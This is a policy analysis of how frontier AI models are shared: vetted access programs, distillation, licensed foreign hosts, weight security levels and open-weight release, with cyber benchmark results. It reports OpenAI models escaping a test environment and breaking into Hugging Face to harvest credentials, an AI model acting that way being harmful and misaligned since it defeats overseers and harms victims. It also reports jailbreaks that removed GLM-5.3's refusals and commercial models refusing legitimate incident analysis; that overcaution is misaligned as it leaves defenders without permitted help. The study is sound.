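Most of the eleven outside launch partners were large technology companies, including Microsoft, Google and Apple. The others included security firms such as CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic let members use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. The permitted work included penetration testing, or attacking a system with its owner's agreement. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. After that, members would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million of output.

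Foreign governments and banks quickly asked to join. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported in mid-April that British financial institutions would soon get access. Germany's central bank publicly called for European access. A Singaporean minister told parliament that his government had no direct access and that nobody should assume it would always get new models early. ORF Middle East, a think tank, noted in May that no company outside the US was yet publicly known to be a member. It also reported that the White House had blocked a plan to expand from about 50 organisations to 120, citing national security and a shortage of compute.

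According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the large expansion on 2 June added 150 members based in more than 15 countries. Each member had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic chose organisations whose software would cause a catastrophe if attacked successfully, and it estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* relays a Financial Times list of the countries, which included France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Sweden, India, Japan and South Korea, and described them all as friendly to the US.

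The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had to wait longer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that Anthropic had agreed to admit it, and some later reports counted it as a member from then on, but the two sides were still negotiating. According to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, one open question was how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model. This concerns any defender, because using a hosted model to search for weaknesses means showing the provider the code and possibly the weaknesses.

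On 10 September, the European Commission confirmed that ENISA, the cybersecurity agency for the EU's 27 countries, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 (New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). The agency already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. It gained access to Mythos 5 after a three-month delay and may use it only for defence, and the access does not cover the newer version, 5.1 (Techzine, *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*). The Commission and ENISA are drawing up a European plan for structured access, with a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026.

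In Glasswing's first weeks, its members used their access to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. It is unclear whether vetting can work for many more organisations. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools. Checking 200 large organisations by hand is manageable, but standard rules and shared records will be needed to check 200,000, and some impostors will get through.

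Anthropic has tried two ways of reaching more people. In August it added Mythos 5 to Claude Security, a code-scanning product (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). A product built for one purpose can leave customers less room to ask the model for anything else. In October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program and moved Glasswing's members into the program's Specialized Access tier.

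A vetted login is also worth more to a thief than an ordinary one. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) studies outside experts who test closed models and often need deeper access than customers do. It lists stolen credentials and access that continues after the work ends among the security risks, and recommends giving each tester only the access a task needs, for a limited time. The same precautions make sense for a power company or a ministry, where staff leave and forgotten accounts can stay open for years.

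### When safeguards shut out the defender

Strict safeguards can hinder defenders, as an incident in July 2026 showed. An AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the agent got in through a malicious dataset, collected login details and spread through several internal systems over a weekend.

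Hugging Face's security team had a log of more than 17,000 events and wanted to use AI to work out what had happened. It first tried frontier models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and exploit code. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Hugging Face did not name the commercial models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable.

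Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini (2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*) that defenders cannot have tools that refuse to examine malicious code in the middle of an incident. David Sacks, a former Trump administration AI adviser, argued that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. Delangue's business depends on open models, and Sacks wants the American industry to stay ahead. Hugging Face took a more moderate position in its own disclosure, saying that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models and advising defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before an incident.

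OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* argues, more usefully, that the model could have done the analysis, but the provider couldn't check that the logs came from Hugging Face's systems or that the person asking was authorised to study them. With proof of both, the provider could have made a narrow exception. OpenMined is a non-profit that develops technology for supplying such proof, so it has an interest in this conclusion. However, its diagnosis is consistent with Anthropic's own explanation of what Fable 5 blocks.

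Vetting security teams in advance would solve part of the problem. An approved team could send its logs at once, while a team that applies during a break-in may get an answer too late. But even an approved team would have to send confidential data outside its own systems. Hugging Face said a second benefit of GLM-5.2 was that neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left Hugging Face's systems.

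The refusals probably did limited damage in this case, because a good alternative was available. Hugging Face could use it only because another developer had released the model's weights and Hugging Face had the hardware and staff to run it. A small hospital in the same position might have had neither the hardware nor the staff.

A few days later OpenAI disclosed that the intrusion had come from some of its own most capable models, which had escaped from a test environment while running with reduced safeguards. Safeguards on a hosted service protect against misuse by customers, but the developer's own staff can switch them off. A government that relies on a foreign host therefore has to trust the host's internal security as well as its rules for users.

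### Copying a model through its answers

Developers can also copy some of a hosted model's ability through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Companies legitimately use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models. When a competitor does it without permission, it defeats Shevlane's second aim for structured access, even if no one steals the model's files.

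The new model learns whatever the answers demonstrate, such as how to repair a program, plan a long task or explain a proof. The copier does not get the original model's weights, and it learns little about abilities that its prompts never drew out. Its training data also lacks any answers that the filters blocked. Many providers show only a summary of the model's step-by-step reasoning, which withholds some of the most useful material. The copier still needs a capable model of its own to start from and enough compute to train it. The copy does not come with the original's filters and monitoring, so any safeguards on it depend largely on whoever trains it.

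The known campaigns have been large. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 3.4 million of them to Moonshot. For comparison, DeepSeek had used about 800,000 examples to distil its own R1 reasoning model into smaller ones. The same month, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to draw out the reasoning of its Gemini models.

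Distillation is hard to spot from any one account's usage. The 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported were spread across 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Providers therefore look for signs that connect accounts, such as shared payment methods, similar network addresses and activity that rises and falls together. They also look for prompts that repeat one narrow task with small variations, which a person at work would rarely send. Anthropic said MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release during MiniMax's campaign.

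A provider that detects copying can limit it by closing the copier's accounts, but the copier keeps the answers it has already collected. These disclosures also come from companies that want to hold back their competitors, and Anthropic used its own to argue for export controls on chips. The number of exchanges shows how hard someone tried to copy a model, but it is weak evidence of how much the copy improved as a result.

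In July 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with strong results on general tests. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the model's uneven abilities support the charge. Kimi K3 did much worse than the leading American models on cyber tests. Fable's filters block advanced offensive cyber requests, so training on its answers would provide plenty of examples of good programming but very few of advanced attacks.

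The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. American government testers found that Chinese models had trailed American ones on cyber tasks since early 2025, long before Fable existed, so such a gap can arise without Fable. Moonshot may simply have trained its model less on cyber tasks. The timing was also tight. Fable 5 first appeared in June and was offline for more than half of that month, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. Fable's answers could have contributed to a late round of training, but probably not to the whole model. Anthropic's February accusation makes it easier to believe that Moonshot would copy Claude, but it concerned earlier versions. Account records that tied Moonshot to large numbers of Fable prompts would be much stronger evidence than test scores.

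If The Decoder is right, filters have a benefit their designers may not have planned, because an answer the provider blocks cannot train anyone else's model. The benefit is limited because skill at ordinary programming carries over to hacking. The British and American testers found that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks when told to, and its safeguards did not stop it. Anything Moonshot learned from Claude is now in weights that anyone can download, and neither Anthropic nor Moonshot can monitor how it is used there.

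## Placing the weights with a licensed host abroad

A country that wants to use a foreign model without sending its secrets abroad can ask for a copy to run at home. If export law allows, the developer places the weights with a licensed host there, which may be a company or a public agency. The host can adapt the model to local languages and records before offering it to local users.

Some governments also want a model that nobody else can switch off. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a government holding the weights of an open-weight model no longer depends on the vendor's policies or finances. A licensed copy gives the same independence only if the developer has no way to shut it off, and a developer worried about misuse will want one.

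### Belfield's allied partnership

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a joint project of the United States, its allies and leading Western AI companies. The allies would include Britain, some EU countries, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. Members would pool money for a computing cluster, because Belfield expected a leading cluster to cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. The cluster would be in the United States, protected by American security agencies. The United States would probably make the main decisions, but allies could object or leave.

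The project's members would first agree on a pilot, order the next generation of chips in advance, and train and test one frontier model. If that went well, they would repeat the process every year or two. Later, the project would absorb other Western projects by getting priority access to the best chips. China would stay outside because of the risk of espionage, although the project could host inspections to reassure it.

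Belfield describes two ways for members to use the trained model. Under the first, users in every member country get API access directly from the partnership, which keeps the weights in one place and lowers the risk of theft and misuse. Under the second, the partnership transfers the weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each country, which fine-tune the model for particular uses and offer their own API access. Belfield includes this option because states and companies may want the weights themselves, and because running the model in several places could be more efficient and give users faster replies. Belfield does not choose between the two, but makes the second conditional on sufficiently secure information systems.

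The second option is modeled on an arrangement for supplying nuclear fuel. A central plant enriches uranium to the low level that power stations need and ships it to them, while the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that nobody diverts it. A similar agency for AI would oversee the transfer of weights and monitor the hosts to stop them from copying the model or fine-tuning it in ways that add dangerous capabilities.

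Weights are harder to inspect than uranium. An inspector can measure nuclear fuel and find some missing, but copying weights leaves the original in place. Inspectors would therefore have to check who had opened the files and what had run on the chips. A copied model can also be used immediately, whereas low-enriched uranium needs much more processing before anyone can make a bomb from it.

Belfield's own reasoning also counts against the second option. The paper warns that spreading the training cluster over several countries could weaken security and make monitoring harder, and putting the finished weights in each country has the same drawbacks. The paper ranks the allied project as more resistant to misuse than a company's or a single nation's, but that ranking concerns misuse by whoever runs the project, such as a government that uses AI to weaken its own democracy. It is little guide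 to what a dozen separate hosts might do.

### Closed models on customers' machines

Nobody has built the partnership, but Google already sells something close to its second option. In August 2025 it made Gemini generally available on Google Distributed Cloud, a version of its cloud that runs on the customer's premises. TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* described Gemini as the first closed frontier model offered this way. At the time, Anthropic and OpenAI did not support on-premises use of their latest models. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* lists early adopters including the Japanese telecoms company KDDI and three Singapore government bodies, one of which belongs to the defence ministry.

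Google offers a connected version and an air-gapped one, which has no link to outside networks. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, customers of the connected version buy and maintain the hardware, a single Dell server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. Google supplies and manages the software, and a Google technician visits to set it up. The weights are therefore in the customer's building, but they run in "confidential virtual machines", sealed environments that the rest of the server should not be able to read. The customer has one interface for sending the model conversations and another for listing the available models, and neither allows fine-tuning.

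Google also checks continually over the internet that the server is running the approved software. According to Google Cloud, if the connection fails for more than 30 minutes, the model shuts down until the connection is restored. The only model Google Cloud lists for this version is Gemini 2.5 Flash, a light model from 2025, which limits what a misbehaving customer could gain.

Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* describes the air-gapped version as Google-engineered hardware and software operated entirely within the customer's "sovereign perimeter". The system needs no connection to Google, and Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* states that customers can host, control and manage it themselves. In practice the customer holds the weights, and Google has no network path to them.

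Sellers use the word "sovereign" loosely, so a government that wants independence should ask how long the model would keep running if the supplier stopped responding. Google's connected version would keep running for half an hour.

Other companies can act as the host. Cirrascale, an American cloud company, announced in April 2026 that it would offer Gemini in its own or its customers' data centres, either connected or air-gapped. Its role is similar to that of Belfield's licensed entities, although it is in the same country as the developer.

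OpenAI has placed a model with the US government. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that OpenAI's o3 was running on its Venado supercomputer, which had moved to a classified network earlier that year. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* said that researchers at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, would share the machine. The weights are therefore on a government computer that cannot be reached from the public internet. The case shows that a leading developer will accept this arrangement for its own government, but accepting it for a foreign government is a much harder decision.

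### With and without a connection

The answers to the five questions depend heavily on whether the developer can still reach the host's machines.

| | Host the developer can reach | Host cut off from outside networks |
|---|---|---|
| What can the recipient make the system do? | Whatever the approved software allows, plus any fine-tuning in the licence | The same at first, and more if the host alters the software |
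| Can it remove the safeguards? | Only by defeating the hardware protection or through permitted fine-tuning | By the same means, with more time and nobody checking |
| Does the provider see the use? | Only if the host agrees to share its logs | No, unless the host admits inspectors |
| Can the provider withdraw it? | Yes, if the model needs the provider's regular approval to run | Not remotely |
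| Can the recipient pass it on? | It can serve other users, but copying the weights means defeating the protection | The same, with less chance that anyone notices |

A connection does not by itself let the developer monitor use. Google's checks verify which software is running, but the customer's data stays on site. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that customers also get the audit logs. Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* advertises a single licence per server, with no usage limits or tracking. This mainly concerns billing, but a provider that doesn't measure use loses one way of noticing unusual activity. If the GTG-1002 spies had worked through a host like this, only the host could have detected them.

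A developer could make access to the logs a condition of the licence, or have an independent inspector read them and report only suspected misuse. Either would give the host less privacy than it wanted. If the host runs the model with no outside network connection, the developer could design the software to stop on a set date unless somebody brings a new key by hand. That would work as long as the host could not tamper with the software or the clock.

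### The host state, its staff and thieves

A government that wants to misuse a model hosted by its developer has to get past the developer's monitoring. If the government is the licensed host, it does the monitoring itself, and if the host is a private company, the government may be able to order it to cooperate and keep quiet. An election or a coup can also give control of the model to people the developer would not have approved.

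*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including bribery, armed break-ins and military takeover. Most of its analysis of state attackers assumes foreign spies working in secret, but it warns that weights will be much harder for companies to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for operations on their own soil. A developer therefore has to consider how the host country's government behaves as well as how secure the host is.

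The host's staff could leak the weights for their own reasons, whatever their government's aims. Belfield cites Klaus Fuchs, a British citizen who worked on the Manhattan Project and passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. There have already been smaller leaks in AI. RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of LLaMA to researchers who applied for them, and about a week after the announcement somebody posted them online. In 2024 the head of the French developer Mistral blamed a leak on an employee of a customer with early access. Both developers had relied on recipients to keep the files private, so these leaks are evidence against trusting a contract alone, but not against Google's sealed servers.

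Using several hosts helps thieves, who can choose the worst-defended copy. If ten hosts each have an independent 2% chance of losing the weights to theft in a given year, the chance that at least one loses them is about 18%. One theft is enough, because nobody can recall a stolen copy.

### Which attackers each security level should stop

RAND interviewed security and AI experts and defined five security levels, each with a list of measures. Its analysis covers models that a separate organisation runs on its own premises, so a developer can use the levels to set requirements for a host.

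| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers and encrypted in transit |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups and insiders | Few people with access, and only through software that makes copying hard |
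| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

The experts largely agreed on the lower security levels but disagreed about the upper ones. Some thought SL3 measures would keep out any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the best state hackers. RAND itself judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. Belfield wrote the same year that no company met even SL3, so a host that reached SL4 would have been better protected than the developers.

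In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out a draft of what developers would have to start building now to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They describe the attacker as comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Their design keeps each copy of the weights inside one building, on a network with no outside connection, and physically limits how fast data can leave. For example, a cable carrying 100 kilobytes a second could deliver text to several hundred users at once, but a thief using its full capacity would need nearly four months to extract a terabyte of weights.

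RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic about data centres that only run finished models, and concludes that proven technology is enough to build them at SL5 today. They would have limited connectivity, fixed software and tight restrictions on entry, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A defence ministry with a few hundred users might accept those limits, but a host that serves a country's schools and hospitals, and keeps adapting the model for them, probably could not.

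Adapting a model can also require the developer to give advice and share some of its know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that a brief conversation can be enough to reveal some valuable techniques. Unlike weights, these techniques are not stored in one file that a host can secure.

### Weights the host can run but not read

Encryption protects weights in storage or on the way to a host, but a chip has to compute with them to run the model. Methods for computing on encrypted data are still too slow for large models, as Anthropic explains in a white paper with the security company Irregular, so hardware in the host's building has to decrypt the weights.

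Confidential computing lets the host use a model without reading its files, by decrypting the weights only inside a protected part of the hardware. The developer sends the weights encrypted, and the host's machine produces a signed report of its hardware and the software it is running, a step known as attestation. If the report matches what the developer approved, the developer releases a key that works only inside the protected area.

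In 2024, RAND called confidential computing promising but not ready for production. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) assumes it is feasible and measures how much it slows a model down. With the right software and settings, a protected model ran almost as fast as an unprotected one.

The protection has limits that matter for a host abroad. *CloakLM* (2026) says the weights are unencrypted in the AI chip's own memory, guarded only by access controls, but the benchmarking paper describes them as encrypted there too. Thiergart and colleagues add that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor for part of their protection, and that commercial suppliers do not design against physical attacks.

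Confidential computing should seriously hinder a remote hacker or a curious administrator, because neither can take the machine apart, but a host government can take the server to a laboratory and work on it for as long as it likes. A developer that does not trust that government would do better to keep the weights and offer hosted access, or to send only a model it could accept losing.

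## Releasing the weights to everyone

A developer that releases a model's weights knowingly gives up control over who uses the model and how. It puts the files on a public site such as Hugging Face, where anyone can then download them, run them and train them further without an account, an identity check or a licensed host.

Anyone who downloads the weights can use all of the model's capabilities and add new ones through further training. They can also fine-tune the model to remove its refusals and run it without filters. The developer cannot see how the model is used, withdraw it or stop anyone from passing it on.

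### A one-way decision

Suppose a developer learns, a month after releasing a model's weights, that the model can help someone make a dangerous virus. Nobody can recall the copies, so Tse and colleagues accept that the response has to come from the wider ecosystem, for example from possible victims who improve their defences. If the developer had hosted the model instead, it could have blocked the requests the same day.

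Releasing the weights also allows uses that nobody could foresee at the time. Fine-tuning methods and the tools people attach to models improve, so the same weights can become more dangerous years after their release.

Developers keep some weak influence over how released weights are used. Moonshot attached a restrictive licence to Kimi K3, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, but a licence mainly restrains people who worry about being sued. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and *Beyond the Binary* mentions allegations that Meta's models served Chinese military purposes anyway. Licence restrictions also tend to get lost when somebody uploads an altered version. A developer can hide a fingerprint in the weights to show which model a copy descends from, though Tse and colleagues note that a determined user can defeat it. A fingerprint that survives helps investigators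 only after an attack.

Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse a release into four groups. Ordinary users run whatever they can download. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine, professional teams can retrain it thoroughly, and a few well-resourced actors can match the original developer. A release reaches all four groups at once, and the more skilled groups can publish altered versions for ordinary users to run. Hobbyists already do this with popular models, advertising versions that no longer refuse anything.

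### The joint test of Kimi K3

How much this matters depends on what the model can do. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3's hacking ability shortly before Moonshot published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the results.

One test, ExploitBench from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. It scores how far the model gets towards turning each flaw into a working attack. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker hijack the target. The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly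 20 hours.

The table compares Kimi K3 with the strongest American closed models. Their average ExploitBench score comes from *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

| | Kimi K3 | Strongest American closed models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws turned into full code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
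| Average progress through the network | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 of 32 |
| Attempts that completed the network | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the two best |

Kimi K3 was well behind, but it had overtaken GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model at hacking a month earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench and reached step 11 on average.

The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the most those models could do. The public versions have those safeguards on, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The comparison therefore fairly measures how far Moonshot trailed its rivals, but it overstates the difference for an anonymous attacker, who can use everything Kimi K3 can do but has to get past the safeguards to get the same from an American model.

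The simulated network was also easier to attack than a real one. It had no defenders, setting off alarms had no consequences for the models, and the designers had built in a route to the end. Ten attempts is also a small sample, and one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to over 40%. The one success still shows that a model anyone can now download can carry out an attack of this kind from beginning to end.

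The security company Irregular tested its own copy of Kimi K3. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model was particularly good at adapting publicly known techniques to turn partial access into a complete attack. That fits the joint results, in which Kimi K3 got a long way through a vulnerable network but never fully exploited a flaw in a modern browser.

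The next model, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by Irregular, the best result Irregular had recorded from an openly available model (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)). A report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before users had received the fixes.

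GLM-5.3 is trained to refuse harmful requests. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic got past these refusals between 64% and 100% of the time, using simple techniques that failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and has an interest in showing that closed models are safer. The weak refusals matter mainly for casual users, since anyone able to fine-tune the model could have removed stronger ones.

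### How far behind open-weight models are

The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. During this lag, defenders can use the closed model to fix their systems before everyone else has an equally good model.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models trailed the closed frontier in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI tested open-weight models on 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks, then looked for the closed model that had done about as well. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6 (February) on the short tasks but only Opus 4.5 (the previous November) on the networks. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. Barry's *Open-weight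 AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a different index and put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier.

The lag is shorter for general ability, averaging four months since January 2026 according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days from the release of the first publicly available closed model with the same score on a general index to the release of each open model's weights. By this measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, was 64 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind.

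The lag also grows between releases. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. Raschka's figure of 64 days is therefore the lag at its shortest. He counts only models the public could use and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, suspected that such tuning had raised some of Kimi K3's general scores. He has a stake in the comparison as a co-founder of Anthropic, but the joint test supports his suspicion, at least on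 hacking.

AISI's most recent result suggests that the lag has stopped shrinking while the abilities of downloadable models keep rising. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports tests on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the old ones. In June, Anthropic had given Mythos 5 only to approved organisations. Five months later, anyone could download a model that did about as well on those networks, although neither model completed the hardest one AISI tried.

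Five months would have been long enough for an organisation that started in June and patched at the median pace Moody's found, 87 days. But many organisations had no access to Mythos 5 in June, and half of all patches take longer than 87 days.

### Fine-tuning for the worst case

Tests like these measure what a model can do as published. An attacker may train it further, so the published score is only a lower limit on what the model could do after that training. Developers can get closer to the upper limit by training the model as an attacker would and testing the result.

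Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested how dangerous a capable adversary could make the larger one. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained that model to be as strong as they could in biology and hacking, then compared it with OpenAI's closed o3 model and with other open-weight models. The altered model did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its threshold for high risk in both areas. It may have been more capable in biology than existing open-weight models, but only slightly. OpenAI took these results into account when it decided to release the models.

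The study is right to measure the model that an attacker could build, but its findings will soon be out of date. The researchers had a large company's expertise but limited time, while attackers can keep working on the same weights for years. The study also compared the model with other open-weight models available in mid-2025, and the company that ran the comparison wanted to release the model.

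More recent evidence comes from developers improving their own open models. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.AI produced GLM-5.3 solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* likewise describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more post-training. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of tasks, while a version of K3.1 Pro that Moonshot trained without removing any hacking material solved 90.5%.

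Kimi K3's weights scored 0 of 41 on full code execution in July, but by October a model built from them was far better at attacking software. The effect is similar to what an attacker would aim for, though neither company was trying to simulate one. Few outsiders could repeat the work, because it took a leading developer's staff and a great deal of computing power, but a government could do it in secret. Anyone who relied on the July scores when deciding whether to release the weights would have badly underestimated what a government could get from them.

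Better refusals would not have closed the gap between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that this gap grows as models get larger. Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove and to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. In some cases, fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples brought the knowledge back, which suggests that unlearning had hidden it rather than erased it.

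### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by removing hazardous material, such as papers on making pathogens more harmful, from the training data before training begins. Fine-tuning can't uncover knowledge the model never learned, so an attacker has to find the missing material and train the model on it.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained some models on ordinary data and others on data from which they had filtered material relevant to biological weapons. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such material, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. They did no worse than the unfiltered models on unrelated subjects.

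However, filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them, for example through a search tool. The models were also small, with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, about 400 times as many. A larger model may be better at inferring the removed information from what remains. Tse and colleagues say that researchers do not yet know which training material produces which abilities.

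According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training so that the open release would not extend what freely available models could do. The released model solved 81% of the tasks in the in-house test, compared with 90.5% for the version trained with that material.

The cuts achieved Moonshot's own aim. The uncut model would have exceeded DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test, but the released model did not. The released model also failed 19% of tasks, about twice the uncut model's 9.5%.

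The cuts look much smaller when measured against Kimi K3. The extra training would have raised the score by 57 points, and the released model kept 48 of them. K3.1 Pro is built on Kimi K3, so the cuts could affect only what the later training added, not anything already in Kimi K3. AISI compared Mythos 5 with the released model, after the cuts.

Hacking is probably harder to filter out of training data than biology. Developers can identify most papers on dangerous pathogens by their subject, but much of what a model needs to attack programs is knowledge of how they work and why they fail. Removing that knowledge would make the model less useful to defenders, who have to find the same flaws as attackers. It would also ruin the model's ability to program, and Moonshot wanted a model that rivalled Claude at programming.

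A well-resourced recipient could try to put the missing skill back. Estimating how much that would cost requires the kind of test OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, since Moonshot's three scores don't measure it. Filtering is still worth doing because it costs the developer little and every later attacker has to pay to reverse it, but it can't make a model that is very good at software safe to give to everyone.

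### The case for release

Open weights let outsiders check a developer's claims. Anyone can test a hosted model by asking it questions, but some research, including some of AISI's work on making models easier to inspect, requires access to the model's internal workings. Open weights also let researchers repeat one another's experiments on the same model, whereas a hosted model may change or disappear between studies.

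People can adapt an open model to needs that no large company would serve. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), published by Mozilla, an advocate for open technology, opens with a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori and East African farmers who diagnose sick cassava plants using a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal. These are good examples of what openness can do, but weaker arguments for releasing a frontier model. A model that fits on a phone has little in common with one that can attack a company's network, and a government could restrict the second kind without restricting the first.

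Defenders also benefit from open weights. The clearest case is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 during its July break-in. Open models can also be very cheap to run. AISI estimated that one full run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A small security team could afford dozens of runs at the lowest price, but so could a criminal, who can exploit a flaw without waiting for anyone to install a fix.

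Of the benefits of open release, independence depends most on releasing strong models. A ministry that has downloaded the weights and has the hardware to run them can keep its data at home and rely on a model that no supplier can alter or withdraw, because release is permanent. A small open model is not enough if the ministry's work needs the best available model, and a hosted or licensed model leaves the supplier with some control.

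There is little evidence on how large these benefits are. *Beyond the Binary* found few studies of what advanced open-weight models contribute to the economy, and relied on figures for open-source software and open science in general. A developer deciding whether to release a model should assess its benefits in the same way as its risks, by asking what it adds to the open-weight models people already have.

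### Whether restriction backfires

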